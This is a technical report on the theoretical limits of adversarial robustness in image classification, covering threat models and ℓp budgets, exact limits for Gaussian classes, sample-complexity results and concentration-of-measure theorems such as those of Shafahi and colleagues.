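# How the data, the attacker and the distance measure set the limits of adversarial robustness

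## The claim and the concepts it needs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, gives two typical cases: a stop sign that a driving system reads as a speed limit, and malicious software edited to slip past a detector while still doing its damage. Researchers first demonstrated such inputs in 2013. They have since proposed many defences, but new attacks quickly broke most of them.

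That record led Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) to ask, in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, whether any defence could work. They concluded that the question is "ill-posed". They argued that every classification problem has a limit on robustness that no classifier can escape, but that the limit depends on the dataset, the strength of the attacker and the metric, which is the rule for measuring the size of a change.

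Anyone who asks whether adversarial examples are inevitable has to say how much the attacker may change the picture. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten equally common classes, including cats, ships and trucks, illustrates the two extremes. If the attacker may change nothing, a classifier makes only its ordinary mistakes. But an attacker who may repaint the whole picture can turn any photograph into any other, so the classifier can do no better than always answering "ship", which is wrong nine times in ten.

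Part of the claim is close to a truism, since some lowest achievable error always exists, though it may be zero. The substantive part is how the limit depends on the three factors and how high it is for data that people care about. Shafahi and colleagues thought it impossible to know the exact properties of real image distributions, but they suspected that for complex images the limits "may be far worse than our intuition tells us".

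### Classifiers, budgets and norms

A classifier is a function f that gives every possible input one label. Each image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and therefore a point in a high-dimensional cube. The classifier divides this cube into regions, one per label. Three datasets come up often. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, each with 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 images have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually receive each one as 150,528 numbers.

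The attacker starts from an input x with correct label y and may change it to any x′ within distance ε of x, where ε is the perturbation budget. Distance is usually measured with an ℓp norm. The table shows the sizes of two changes to one CIFAR-10 image under these norms.

| Norm | What it measures | Every number changed by 8/255 | One number changed by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any number | 0.031 | 0.5 |
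| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of the change | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 0.5 |
| ℓ0 | how many numbers changed | 3,072 | 1 |

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, fixed the budgets that most researchers now use: 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Neither CIFAR-10 budget contains the other. Changing every number in an image by 8/255 uses up the ℓ∞ budget exactly but comes to about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget, while changing a single number by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 attacker who changes each number by 8/255 can change only 254 of the 3,072.

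Changes this small can matter because they add up. Suppose a classifier decides by the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, explains that the best ℓ∞ attack moves every input by ε in whichever direction pushes the sum toward the opposite sign. The sum then shifts by ε times the total of the weights' absolute values. With 3,072 weights of 1 or −1 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96, although each input moves by only about 0.031.

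The budget and the norm are part of the threat model, the full statement of what the attacker may do, what it knows and which resources it may use. On the leaderboard, the attacker knows the classifier completely. Most theorems go further and concern only whether a harmful x′ exists, however long it would take to find. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples might exist but be too hard to compute in practice.

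Robust error is the share of inputs that the attacker can turn into errors. For a classifier f and budget ε it is

R(f, ε) = Pr[ some x′ within distance ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y ],

which is the definition that Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, use for the ℓ2 norm. Making no change is always allowed, so inputs that the classifier already gets wrong count too. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error.

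### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The formula compares the classifier's answer on x′ with the label of the original x. Other papers compare it with something else, and the choice can decide what a theorem proves. Write c(x) for the true label of any input x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions:

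- **Prediction change:** f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier changes its answer, and the truth plays no part.
- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the altered input, judged by that input's own true label.
- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ c(x). The altered input no longer gets the label that was correct for the original.

All three definitions cover the same inputs if the classifier labels x correctly and no change within the budget alters the true label. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition truth proximity. When it holds, the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree even if the classifier mislabels x.

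Without truth proximity, the definitions can give very different results for the same rule. Diochnos and colleagues analyzed random strings of bits and rules that answer "yes" only when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 4 bits, and a learning algorithm has produced a rule that checks those 4 and 96 others. By their formulas, an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, but at most 5 on average to reach a string that the rule gets wrong. If the algorithm has instead learned the true rule exactly, about two flips will still change the answer, as they should, but no number of flips will produce an error.

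A perfect classifier thus has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, but it may look vulnerable under the other two. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved that in certain spaces an attacker can push almost any input into a classifier's error region, provided that the region contains some minimum share of inputs, such as 1%. Their theorem does not cover a classifier that makes no errors, but the theorems of Shafahi and colleagues do, because their definition compares the new answer with the class of the original input. That definition can therefore count x′ as adversarial even when its true class has changed, as when a 3 is redrawn as an 8.

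Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, group the Shafahi definition with those based on prediction change. This grouping matters little here because the two tests give the same result for any input that the classifier initially gets right, and the theorems list misclassified inputs as a separate case.

For truth proximity on real images, Croce and colleagues relied on budgets that researchers had chosen to keep the true label the same. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) checked this with a small group of people and estimated that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label at the standard ℓ∞ budget. The three definitions therefore nearly agree there. Below, "adversarial example" and "robust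 error" are defined by the original label unless a theorem uses another definition.

### The robustness limit and the training shortfall

The robustness limit is the lowest robust error that any classifier could reach for a given data distribution and threat model, whether or not anyone knows how to build that classifier. A classifier that reaches the limit is called an adversarial Bayes classifier, for instance in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025). The training shortfall is the difference between the limit and the robust error of the classifiers trained so far.

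In an invented example, ten equally likely inputs lie on a line, with red ones at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and blue ones at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The attacker can move an input by up to 0.6, which is enough to move either the red input at 4 or the blue input at 5 to 4.5. A classifier must give that point one colour, so the attacker can make it misclassify at least one of the two inputs. No classifier can therefore have a robust error below 10%. A classifier that switches from red to blue at 4.7 achieves 10%, because the attacker can make it misclassify only the input at 5.

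Now take a classifier that switches at 4.5 and has also, through some accident of training, labelled the stretch between 2.4 and 2.6 blue. It gets all ten inputs right, so an ordinary test shows nothing amiss. Under attack it loses the inputs at 2, 3, 4 and 5. Its robust error is 40%, of which 10 points are the limit and 30 are shortfall. Better training could remove the 30 points. To remove the other 10, something in the problem has to change: with a budget of 0.4, or with the blue inputs one unit further to the right, the limit drops to zero. (On a line the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms all coincide, so the choice among them matters only when inputs have at least two coordinates.)

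Shafahi and colleagues made the same distinction in their experiments. They attributed the extra fragility of ordinary networks on enlarged digit images to weak training, not to a higher limit.

### Attacks, adversarial training and what a score measures

For a large network, nobody can check every x′ within the budget, so researchers attack the network and count how often they succeed. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the network's loss, a measure of its error, changes with each number in the image. It then moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back into the allowed region if it has left it, and repeats.

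Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built PGD into training. Their adversarial training looks for the network parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss. PGD approximates the inner maximum for each training image, and ordinary training then adjusts the network on the attacked images. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 46% robust accuracy. The leading entry in a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues with 300 million synthetic training images, reaches 73.71%, and 93.68% on images that nobody has attacked.

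Those leaderboard scores come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, and one works without access to the network's gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the network still classified correctly after the earlier attacks.

A score of this kind is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may yet be found (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). For example, the network in second place on the leaderboard classified 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but only 73.10% under a further attack aimed at its design.

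A leaderboard score therefore gives neither a strict upper bound nor a strict lower bound on the robustness limit. The limit is no higher than the top network's true robust error, but the attacks may have underestimated that error, and a network that nobody has trained may do better. Differences between scores don't reliably measure differences between limits either. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the results of 186 leaderboard networks and found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 76.36% on the same images with the ℓ2 budget, and 32.12% on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, with the ℓ∞ budget. The scores vary with the dataset and the metric, but the networks also differ from group to group, and the averages don't show how much of the variation comes from the limit and how much from the shortfall.

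### Two opposite uses of "concentration"

The word "concentration" has two meanings in this literature, so the following two claims do not conflict. Xiong and colleagues report that datasets with high concentration are "inevitably non-robust", and Shafahi and colleagues expect "highly concentrated datasets" to be relatively safe.

Xiong and colleagues refer to concentration of measure, a property of some high-dimensional spaces. The ε-expansion of a set A is A together with every point within distance ε of it. The concentration function α(ε) is the largest probability that can remain outside the ε-expansion of a set that holds at least half of the probability. When α(ε) falls quickly as ε grows, nearly every input is close to any set that is not tiny. This makes robustness hard, because nearly every input is then close to one that the classifier gets wrong, unless such errors are very rare.

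Shafahi and colleagues, and later Pal and colleagues, call a class of data concentrated when most of its probability lies in a very small part of the input space. Pal and colleagues require at least 1 − δ of the class's probability to lie in a region whose volume is at most C·exp(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions and C is a constant. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this sense.

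Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the clash by calling data of this second kind "localized". This report does the same and uses "concentration" only for concentration of measure. Localization tends to help a defender and concentration tends to hurt, but data can have both properties. For example, if two classes occupy the same tiny ball, each is localized, but every point is also a short step from every other, so no classifier can robustly tell the classes apart.

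## A two-class problem whose robustness limit can be calculated exactly

For most data, nobody can calculate the robustness limit. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a formula for it when there are two classes and each follows a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. The formula includes the dataset, the budget and the norm, so it is easy to change one of them and see how the limit changes.

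The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input x consists of d numbers, called features, and follows a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, so the two classes are centred on μ and −μ. The matrix Σ is the same for both classes and describes the noise around these centres, including how widely each feature varies and which features vary together. The attacker may add to x any vector in εB, where ε is the budget and B is a convex set that is symmetric about zero. B can be the unit ball of any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. The result does not cover the ℓ0 attacker, who may change a few features by any amount.

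How far apart the centres are matters only in relation to the noise. The right measure is the Σ-scaled length of a vector v,

‖v‖Σ = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v),

which is simply the Euclidean length divided by σ if the features are independent and each has standard deviation σ. The lowest robust error that any classifier can reach is

Q(α*), where α* is the smallest value of ‖μ − z‖Σ over all z in εB,

and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Q falls quickly, from 50% at t = 0 to 15.9% at 1, 2.3% at 2 and 0.13% at 3. With a budget of zero, the formula reduces to a classical result: the lowest possible clean error, meaning the error on inputs that nobody has attacked, is Q(‖μ‖Σ).

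### Why the formula holds

The proof needs an attack that sets a minimum error rate for every classifier, and a classifier that reaches this minimum under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues found both with optimal transport, the theory of moving one probability distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. The lemmas in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) make a shorter proof possible.

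The attacker picks one vector z in εB, subtracts it from every input of the positive class and adds it to every input of the negative class. The positive inputs now centre on μ − z and the negative ones on −(μ − z), with the same noise. This is now an ordinary classification problem, so by the classical result the classifier's error is at least Q(‖μ − z‖Σ). The attacker chooses the z that brings the centres as close as the budget allows, which makes this bound Q(α*).

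This attacker knows the true label and the two distributions but doesn't use x or the classifier, so keeping the classifier secret would not lower the limit.

For the other direction, take a linear classifier, which answers with the sign of wᵀx for some list of weights w. On a positive input the attacker can reduce wᵀx by at most h(w), the largest value of wᵀz over z in εB. For an ℓ∞ attacker, h(w) is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and for an ℓ2 attacker it is ε times the Euclidean length of w. Before the attack, wᵀx is a normal variable with mean wᵀμ and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). The robust error is therefore

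Q( (wᵀμ − h(w)) / √(wᵀΣw) ),

and by symmetry it is the same for negative inputs.

Now let z* be the attacker's best shift and set w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z*). Since z* is the point of the convex set εB closest to μ, no other point of the set gives a larger wᵀz, so h(w) = wᵀz*. The numerator becomes wᵀ(μ − z*), which equals α* squared, and the denominator equals α*. The robust error is exactly Q(α*). (If the budget is large enough for z* to equal μ, the two classes coincide and the limit is 50%, which a classifier that always gives the same answer attains.)

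So a linear classifier is optimal here, and a deep network could not improve on it.

### Two datasets with the same clean error

Two invented datasets each have 200 independent features with noise of standard deviation 1, so Σ is the identity matrix I. In dataset A, one feature has mean 2, 100 have mean 0.2, and the remaining 99 have mean 0 and carry no information. In dataset B, all 200 features have mean 0.2. The squared means add up to 8 in both datasets, so both have a ‖μ‖Σ of 2.83 and a lowest clean error of 0.23%.

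The best attack depends on the norm:

- An ℓ∞ attacker takes up to ε off every feature at once. A mean of μᵢ shrinks to μᵢ − ε, or to zero if it was smaller than ε.
- An ℓ2 attacker moves straight along μ, which shortens it from 2.83 to 2.83 − ε however the means are distributed over the features.
- An ℓ1 attacker spends the budget on the largest means and cuts them down to a common level.

The table gives the robustness limits that follow from the formula.

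| Attacker and budget | Noise | Limit for A | Limit for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| ℓ2, 0.2 | 1 | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 1 | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| ℓ∞, 0.2 | 1 | 3.6% | 50% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 1 | 5.5% | 50% |
| ℓ1, 1.8 | 1 | 2.2% | 0.35% |
| none | 2 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| ℓ2, 0.2 | 2 | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| ℓ∞, 0.2 | 2 | 18.4% | 50% |

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the attacker erases every feature of B but leaves A with one feature of mean 1.8, and Q(1.8) is 3.6%. The attackers in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rows are not equally strong, since an ℓ∞ change of 0.2 in all 200 features has a Euclidean length of 2.83. But comparing A with B within each row is fair. A is more robust against the ℓ∞ attacker, the two tie against the ℓ2 attacker, and B is more robust against the ℓ1 attacker.

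The effect of the budget also depends on the dataset. Raising the ℓ∞ budget from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 2 percentage points to the limit for A and 42 to the limit for B. Raising it to 0.4 adds about 2 more points for A and nothing for B, because a budget of 0.2 already erases the difference between B's classes. Doubling the noise multiplies A's limit by five against the ℓ∞ attacker with budget 0.2 and by 22 against the ℓ2 attacker with budget 0.2, but leaves B's limit against that ℓ∞ attacker unchanged. In this model, the effects of the dataset, the budget and the norm each depend on the other two, as Shafahi and colleagues argued for classification in general.

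Clean error does not determine the limit either. Dan and colleagues showed this with a more extreme pair of datasets, both with a clean error far below one in a million. At the same ℓ∞ budget, the limit is 50% for the dataset that spreads its signal evenly over all features. For the dataset with its whole signal in a single feature, the limit stays close to the clean error when there are many features.

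### Why the best classifier changes with the budget

In dataset A, the 100 weak features together carry as much information as the strong one, because 100 × 0.2² = 2². Without an attacker, the best classifier uses all of them, with weights proportional to their means. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can cancel the weak features' signal completely, so any weight on them only adds noise. The best classifier then uses only the strong feature.

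The next table applies the error formula for linear classifiers to three sets of weights for dataset A, each optimal for a different ℓ∞ budget.

| Weights optimal for budget | Clean error | Robust error at budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23% | 10.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.35% | 5.6% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 3.6% |

Better training cannot remove this trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. No classifier can achieve both the 0.23% clean error and the 3.6% robust error, because the classifier with the lowest clean error is essentially unique and does not have the lowest robust error.

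Bhagoji and colleagues traced the trade-off to a mismatch between the shape of the noise, which is the ellipsoid of vectors with ‖v‖Σ ≤ 1, and the attacker's shape B. If the two shapes are the same, as with an ℓ2 attacker on data with Σ = I, the best shift z* points along μ, the limit is Q(‖μ‖Σ − ε) as long as ε < ‖μ‖Σ, and one classifier is optimal for every budget. If the shapes differ, the best shift usually points elsewhere and the best weights change direction as the budget grows. But a mismatch need not create a trade-off. In dataset B all features are alike, so equal weights stay optimal for every ℓ∞ budget. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a related result for learning from samples. If the model has only one kind of feature, all forms of adversarial training perform equally well once there is plenty of data.

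An ℓ2 attacker also causes a trade-off if some informative features are noisier than others. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the best weights for any covariance as (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attacker's budget. If the features are independent, each one's weight is its mean divided by the sum of its variance and τ. Suppose one feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and a second has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. They are equally informative on their own, and the best clean classifier gives the second ten times the weight of the first. But an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 is enough to cancel the second feature's mean, and can reduce the first's by only a tenth. The best robust classifier therefore gives the second feature only about 1.6 times the weight of the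 first. This lowers robust error from 8.0% to 2.8% but raises clean error from 0.23% to 1.1%.

Even when the shapes match perfectly, there can still be a trade-off if one class is more common than the other. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derived the optimal rule for Σ = I, an ℓ2 attacker and unequal classes. The direction of the weights stays the same, but the cut-off moves towards the rarer class. In one of their examples, ‖μ‖ is 1, the budget is 0.5 and the positive class makes up 20% of the data. According to their formulas, the best clean classifier has 11.2% clean error and 20.8% robust error, which is slightly worse under attack than the 20% error from always answering "negative". The best robust classifier has 13.7% clean error and 18.6% robust error.

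### Learning the classifier from examples

So far we have assumed that the defender knows μ and Σ, but a real defender has to estimate them from training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), asked how many examples that takes. They gave the mean vector a length of √d, let the noise σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), and considered ℓ∞ attackers with budgets up to ¼. In this setting, using yx from a single labelled example (x, y) as the classifier's weights is enough for a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability.

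An invented case with 3,072 features, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has numbers, shows why one training example is not enough against an attacker. Every mean is 1 or −1 and σ is 5, so each weight learned from one example is mostly noise. This does little harm on clean inputs, because the noise in a new input is unrelated to the noise in the weights, and the clean error is about 1.5%. But an attacker can choose changes that match the noise in the weights. With a budget of 0.25, the attacker can shift the weighted sum by a quarter of the total absolute weight, which roughly cancels the signal and raises the robust error to about 50%. Averaging five examples reduces the noise in the weights and lowers the robust error to about 1%. The robustness limit is practically zero in this case, so the whole 50% was training shortfall.

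Schmidt and colleagues proved that on the order of ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, except at very small budgets, where one example is enough. They also proved that when the means are themselves random, every learning algorithm, linear or not, has an average robust error close to 50% if it gets fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples. For a fixed budget, the extra data needed for robustness therefore grows roughly with the square root of the dimension.

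Bhagoji and colleagues closed the remaining gap of log d. After n examples, the learner has a best estimate of μ, and the earlier formula applies with the estimate in place of μ. The lowest expected robust error is the average of Q(α*) over all the estimates that training might produce. Schmidt and colleagues had counted only the training sets that leave the attacker able to make the two classes coincide. The average also includes those that leave the classes distinguishable but heavily overlapping. (The calculation ignores the learner's remaining uncertainty about μ, which adds a little to the noise and is negligible in the regime that Schmidt and colleagues studied.)

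Both results assume that the means come from a known random distribution. Dan and colleagues dropped this assumption and allowed any covariance and any ℓp attacker with p ≥ 1. They estimated μ and Σ, computed the attacker's best shift for those estimates, and used the weights the formula gives for that shift. This classifier's robust error exceeds the limit by order d/n, and they proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The simple average used by Schmidt and colleagues lacks this guarantee, because with more data it approaches the classifier that is best on clean data. On dataset A with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, its robust error would approach 10.2% rather than the limit of 3.6%.

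Kumano found the same two obstacles in a simplified, linear version of the transformer, the network behind language models. The model learns a new Gaussian task from examples in its input. Adversarial training across many tasks brings its robust error on new tasks down to the limit. Ordinary training leaves that error a fixed amount above the limit, even with unlimited data, if the informative directions differ in noise. Clean prediction needs one example to come within a fixed margin of the lowest possible error, while robust prediction needs on the order of √d examples to come within the same margin.

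Schmidt and colleagues also saw signs of a data shortage on real images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified practically all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. On clean test images, its accuracy was about 87%. The current leading CIFAR-10 network was trained on many synthetic images, which is consistent with a data shortage, but it differs from their network in other ways too.

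Robustness doesn't always require more data than clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every feature is either 1 or −1 and matches a fixed class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need far more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to 1 or −1 undoes every ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. MNIST digits resemble this model because most of their pixels are almost black or almost white. When the researchers put a similar thresholding step at the front of an ordinary network, it became nearly as robust on MNIST at a budget of 0.1 as the best defences of the time. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

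### What a Gaussian model cannot show about images

The exact formula covers two equally common classes with the same covariance. Dobriban and colleagues also studied three Gaussian classes on a line, with 30% of the data in the middle class and 35% in each outer class. The best classifier on clean data reserves an interval for the middle class, but a classifier that never gives the middle label can have a lower robust error. A slight change in the attacker's budget or the class proportions can make the optimal robust classifier jump from one form to the other. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* that the optimal robust classifier is still unknown for larger numbers of classes with different covariances.

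That paper also shows how much work it takes to bring images into Gaussian form. The researchers passed each image through a pretrained encoder network, tuned so that its outputs roughly followed one Gaussian per class. They proved that the mismatch between the true outputs and the fitted Gaussians lowers the guaranteed accuracy by at most √(κ/2), where κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of that mismatch. Even a κ of 0.02 may therefore lower it by as much as 10 percentage points. The attacker changes pixels, not encoder outputs, so the researchers also had to estimate how much the encoder magnifies small changes to each image. On CIFAR-10 they reported a certified accuracy of 78.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. That figure depends on the estimate and describes only one classifier, so it is not the robustness limit for CIFAR-10.

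The lower bound on training data may not carry over to images either. Schmidt and colleagues pointed out that it applies to algorithms that must work for nearly every μ. An algorithm designed for images, for example with convolutional layers that treat all parts of a picture alike, might need less data because it only has to work for the patterns that occur in images. The noise in real images may also be smaller than the theorem assumes.

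A 50% limit in the Gaussian model means that the attack has removed all information about the class. For dataset B at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the attacked inputs of the two classes follow the same distribution, so a person or a machine could only guess. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget, by contrast, people still see the original class in most attacked photographs, so these still contain information about the class that the networks fail to use. But those attacks targeted networks, and people's answers do not show how much information the best possible attack could remove. To estimate limits for real images, Bhagoji and colleagues matched actual pictures from opposite classes instead of using the Gaussian formula.

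## Theorems that rule out a robust classifier

The Gaussian formula requires complete knowledge of both classes. Several theorems, most of them from 2018, assume only that the data are spread out in some particular sense. They imply that any classifier must have a high robust error, however it is built or trained. Unlike the formula, each theorem gives only a minimum for the robust error, which may be far below the exact limit. Sometimes this minimum is below zero, so the theorem rules out no classifier.

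### Why half a sphere is close to everything

If the southern half of a globe of radius 1 is painted, moving the edge of the paint north by 0.1 (about 640 km at Earth's scale) raises the painted share from 50% to 55%. On a half-painted sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the same shift leaves less than one seven-millionth of the surface unpainted.

The difference arises because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1. With 3,072 coordinates, each is typically about 0.018 in size. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so almost every point lies within a few hundredths of the equator. A strip 0.1 wide therefore contains nearly all of the northern half.

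A classifier's regions need not look like half spheres, but the isoperimetric inequality, which Paul Lévy proved for the sphere, covers every shape. Of all sets that fill at least half the sphere, a half sphere has the smallest ε-expansion. A region made of thousands of scattered patches grows at least as much. If distance means the length of the shortest path along the surface, the ε-expansion of any such set in n dimensions misses at most

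δ = √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere.

Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a theorem about classifiers. Every class has a density on the sphere, and V_c is the peak density of class c relative to an even spread. A class with a V_c of 10, for example, covers at least a tenth of the sphere. Call a point vulnerable if the classifier already gets it wrong or if some point within ε of it receives a different label. The theorem states that, for any class to which the classifier gives at most half the sphere, the vulnerable share is at least 1 − V_c·δ. The proof is short:

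1. The classifier labels at most half the sphere c, so the region with other labels fills at least half.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of that other region misses at most δ of the sphere.
3. A point of class c is safe only if it lies outside this expansion. Inside it, the point either has a wrong label already or is within ε of one.
4. The safe points therefore fill at most δ of the sphere, and class c can place at most V_c·δ of its probability there.

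At most one class can cover more than half the sphere, so with ten classes the theorem applies to at least nine. With 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 0.1, more than 99.98% of a class is vulnerable even if its V_c is 1,000. Two random points on this sphere are usually about 1.4 apart, so 0.1 is a small step. The conclusion depends on the data lying on a sphere, with no sharp peaks in their density, and on the attacker being able to move in any direction along the surface.

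### From the sphere to images

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube. No single shape in a cube grows the least for every size and attack budget, so Shafahi and colleagues used an inequality for the Gaussian distribution. Under that distribution, the set of a given probability that grows the least is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary.

The Gaussian bound extends to the cube through a map that takes a point with independent standard normal coordinates and replaces each coordinate with the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. The resulting points are uniformly distributed in the cube. The map also shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5, because the normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π). A Gaussian step of length √(2π)·ε therefore becomes a step of at most ε in the cube. So if a set fills half the cube,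 its ε-expansion in the ℓ2 norm misses at most a fraction Q(√(2π)·ε) of the cube, where Q is the normal tail from the Gaussian formula.

The remaining steps are the same as on the sphere. Let U_c be the peak density of class c, which is 1 if the class fills the cube evenly and larger otherwise. If the classifier gives class c at most half the cube, the vulnerable share of the class is at least

1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

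The original theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noted this misprint and took the correct form from the proof.

With ε = 1 and U_c = 1, at least 99.3% of the class is vulnerable. A step of length 1 is again small, since two random points in a cube with 3,072 dimensions are typically 22.6 apart. But a class with U_c = 1 fills the whole cube evenly, so nobody could tell two such classes apart even without an attacker. In a more sensible example, ten classes divide the cube equally without overlapping, so each has U_c = 10. At ε = 1, at least 93% of each class is then vulnerable, except possibly one class to which the classifier assigns more than half the cube.

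At ε = 0.5, the standard ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, the formula gives no guarantee once U_c exceeds about 6.9, as it does for these ten classes. This weakness comes from simplifying the bound. Any classifier assigns at least one of the ten classes no more than a tenth of the cube, so the region with other labels covers at least nine tenths, whereas the formula assumes only half. With this larger region and the exact normal tail, the bound shows that at least 94% of that class is vulnerable at ε = 0.5.

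For the other norms, the vulnerable share is at least

- **ℓ1:** 1 − U_c · √n · exp(−πε²/n) / (2πε), again with the corrected exponent;
- **ℓ0:** 1 − 2U_c · exp(−ε²/n), where ε is the number of values that the attacker may change.

An ℓ1 attacker needs √n times the ℓ2 budget for the same guarantee, where n is the number of input values. With 3,072 values and U_c = 1, a 99.3% guarantee requires an ℓ1 budget of 55.4, which is an average change of 0.018 per value.

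The ℓ0 bound comes from a different inequality, by Michel Talagrand, on how many coordinates must change before a point enters a given set. With U_c = 1, changing about 65 of the 3,072 values is enough to guarantee that half the class is vulnerable. The bound is loose at such small budgets, because a classifier that gives an evenly spread class at most half the cube already gets at least half of the class wrong before any values change. The bound becomes informative at slightly larger budgets, and changing 128 values, about 4% of the total, makes at least 99% of the class vulnerable.

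### How quickly peaked classes empty the bound

These guarantees matter only when U_c is small, and in high dimensions it rarely is. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a smaller cube that covers 99.9% of the range of each of the 3,072 values. The smaller cube's volume is 0.999 to the power of 3,072, or 4.6% of the full cube, so the class has a U_c of about 21.6. The table shows how the budgets grow as such a class uses less of each range.

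| Share of each range used | U_c | ℓ2 budget for 99% vulnerable | Changed values (ℓ0) for 99% vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.95 | 128 |
| 99.9% | 21.6 | 1.33 | 161 |
| 99% | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 3.2 | 334 |
| 90% | about 10¹⁴¹ | 10.2 | 1,006 |
| 50% | about 10⁹²⁵ | 26.0 | 2,561 |

The budget grows only with the square root of the logarithm of U_c, so it increases fairly little when U_c rises to 10¹³. At 90%, however, the ℓ2 attacker needs about twenty times the standard budget. At 50%, the required budget exceeds the typical distance between two random points in the cube, so the guarantee is meaningless in practice. Real image classes are far from evenly spread, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found the bound vacuous for every image class they measured.

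However, a bound that rules nothing out is not evidence of robustness. If two classes were both spread evenly over the same cube with sides of 0.9, no classifier could tell them apart, yet U_c would have more than 140 digits. U_c measures how tightly each class is packed, not how far apart the classes are.

The theorem's implications for resolution depend on the same issue. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rewrote the bound for a fixed mean squared change γ per value, so that ε² = nγ. The exponential term then shrinks as n grows, and if U_c stayed bounded, nearly every image would become vulnerable at high enough resolution. But U_c also grows with resolution, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Shafahi and colleagues proved that the two effects cancel for images enlarged by copying pixels.

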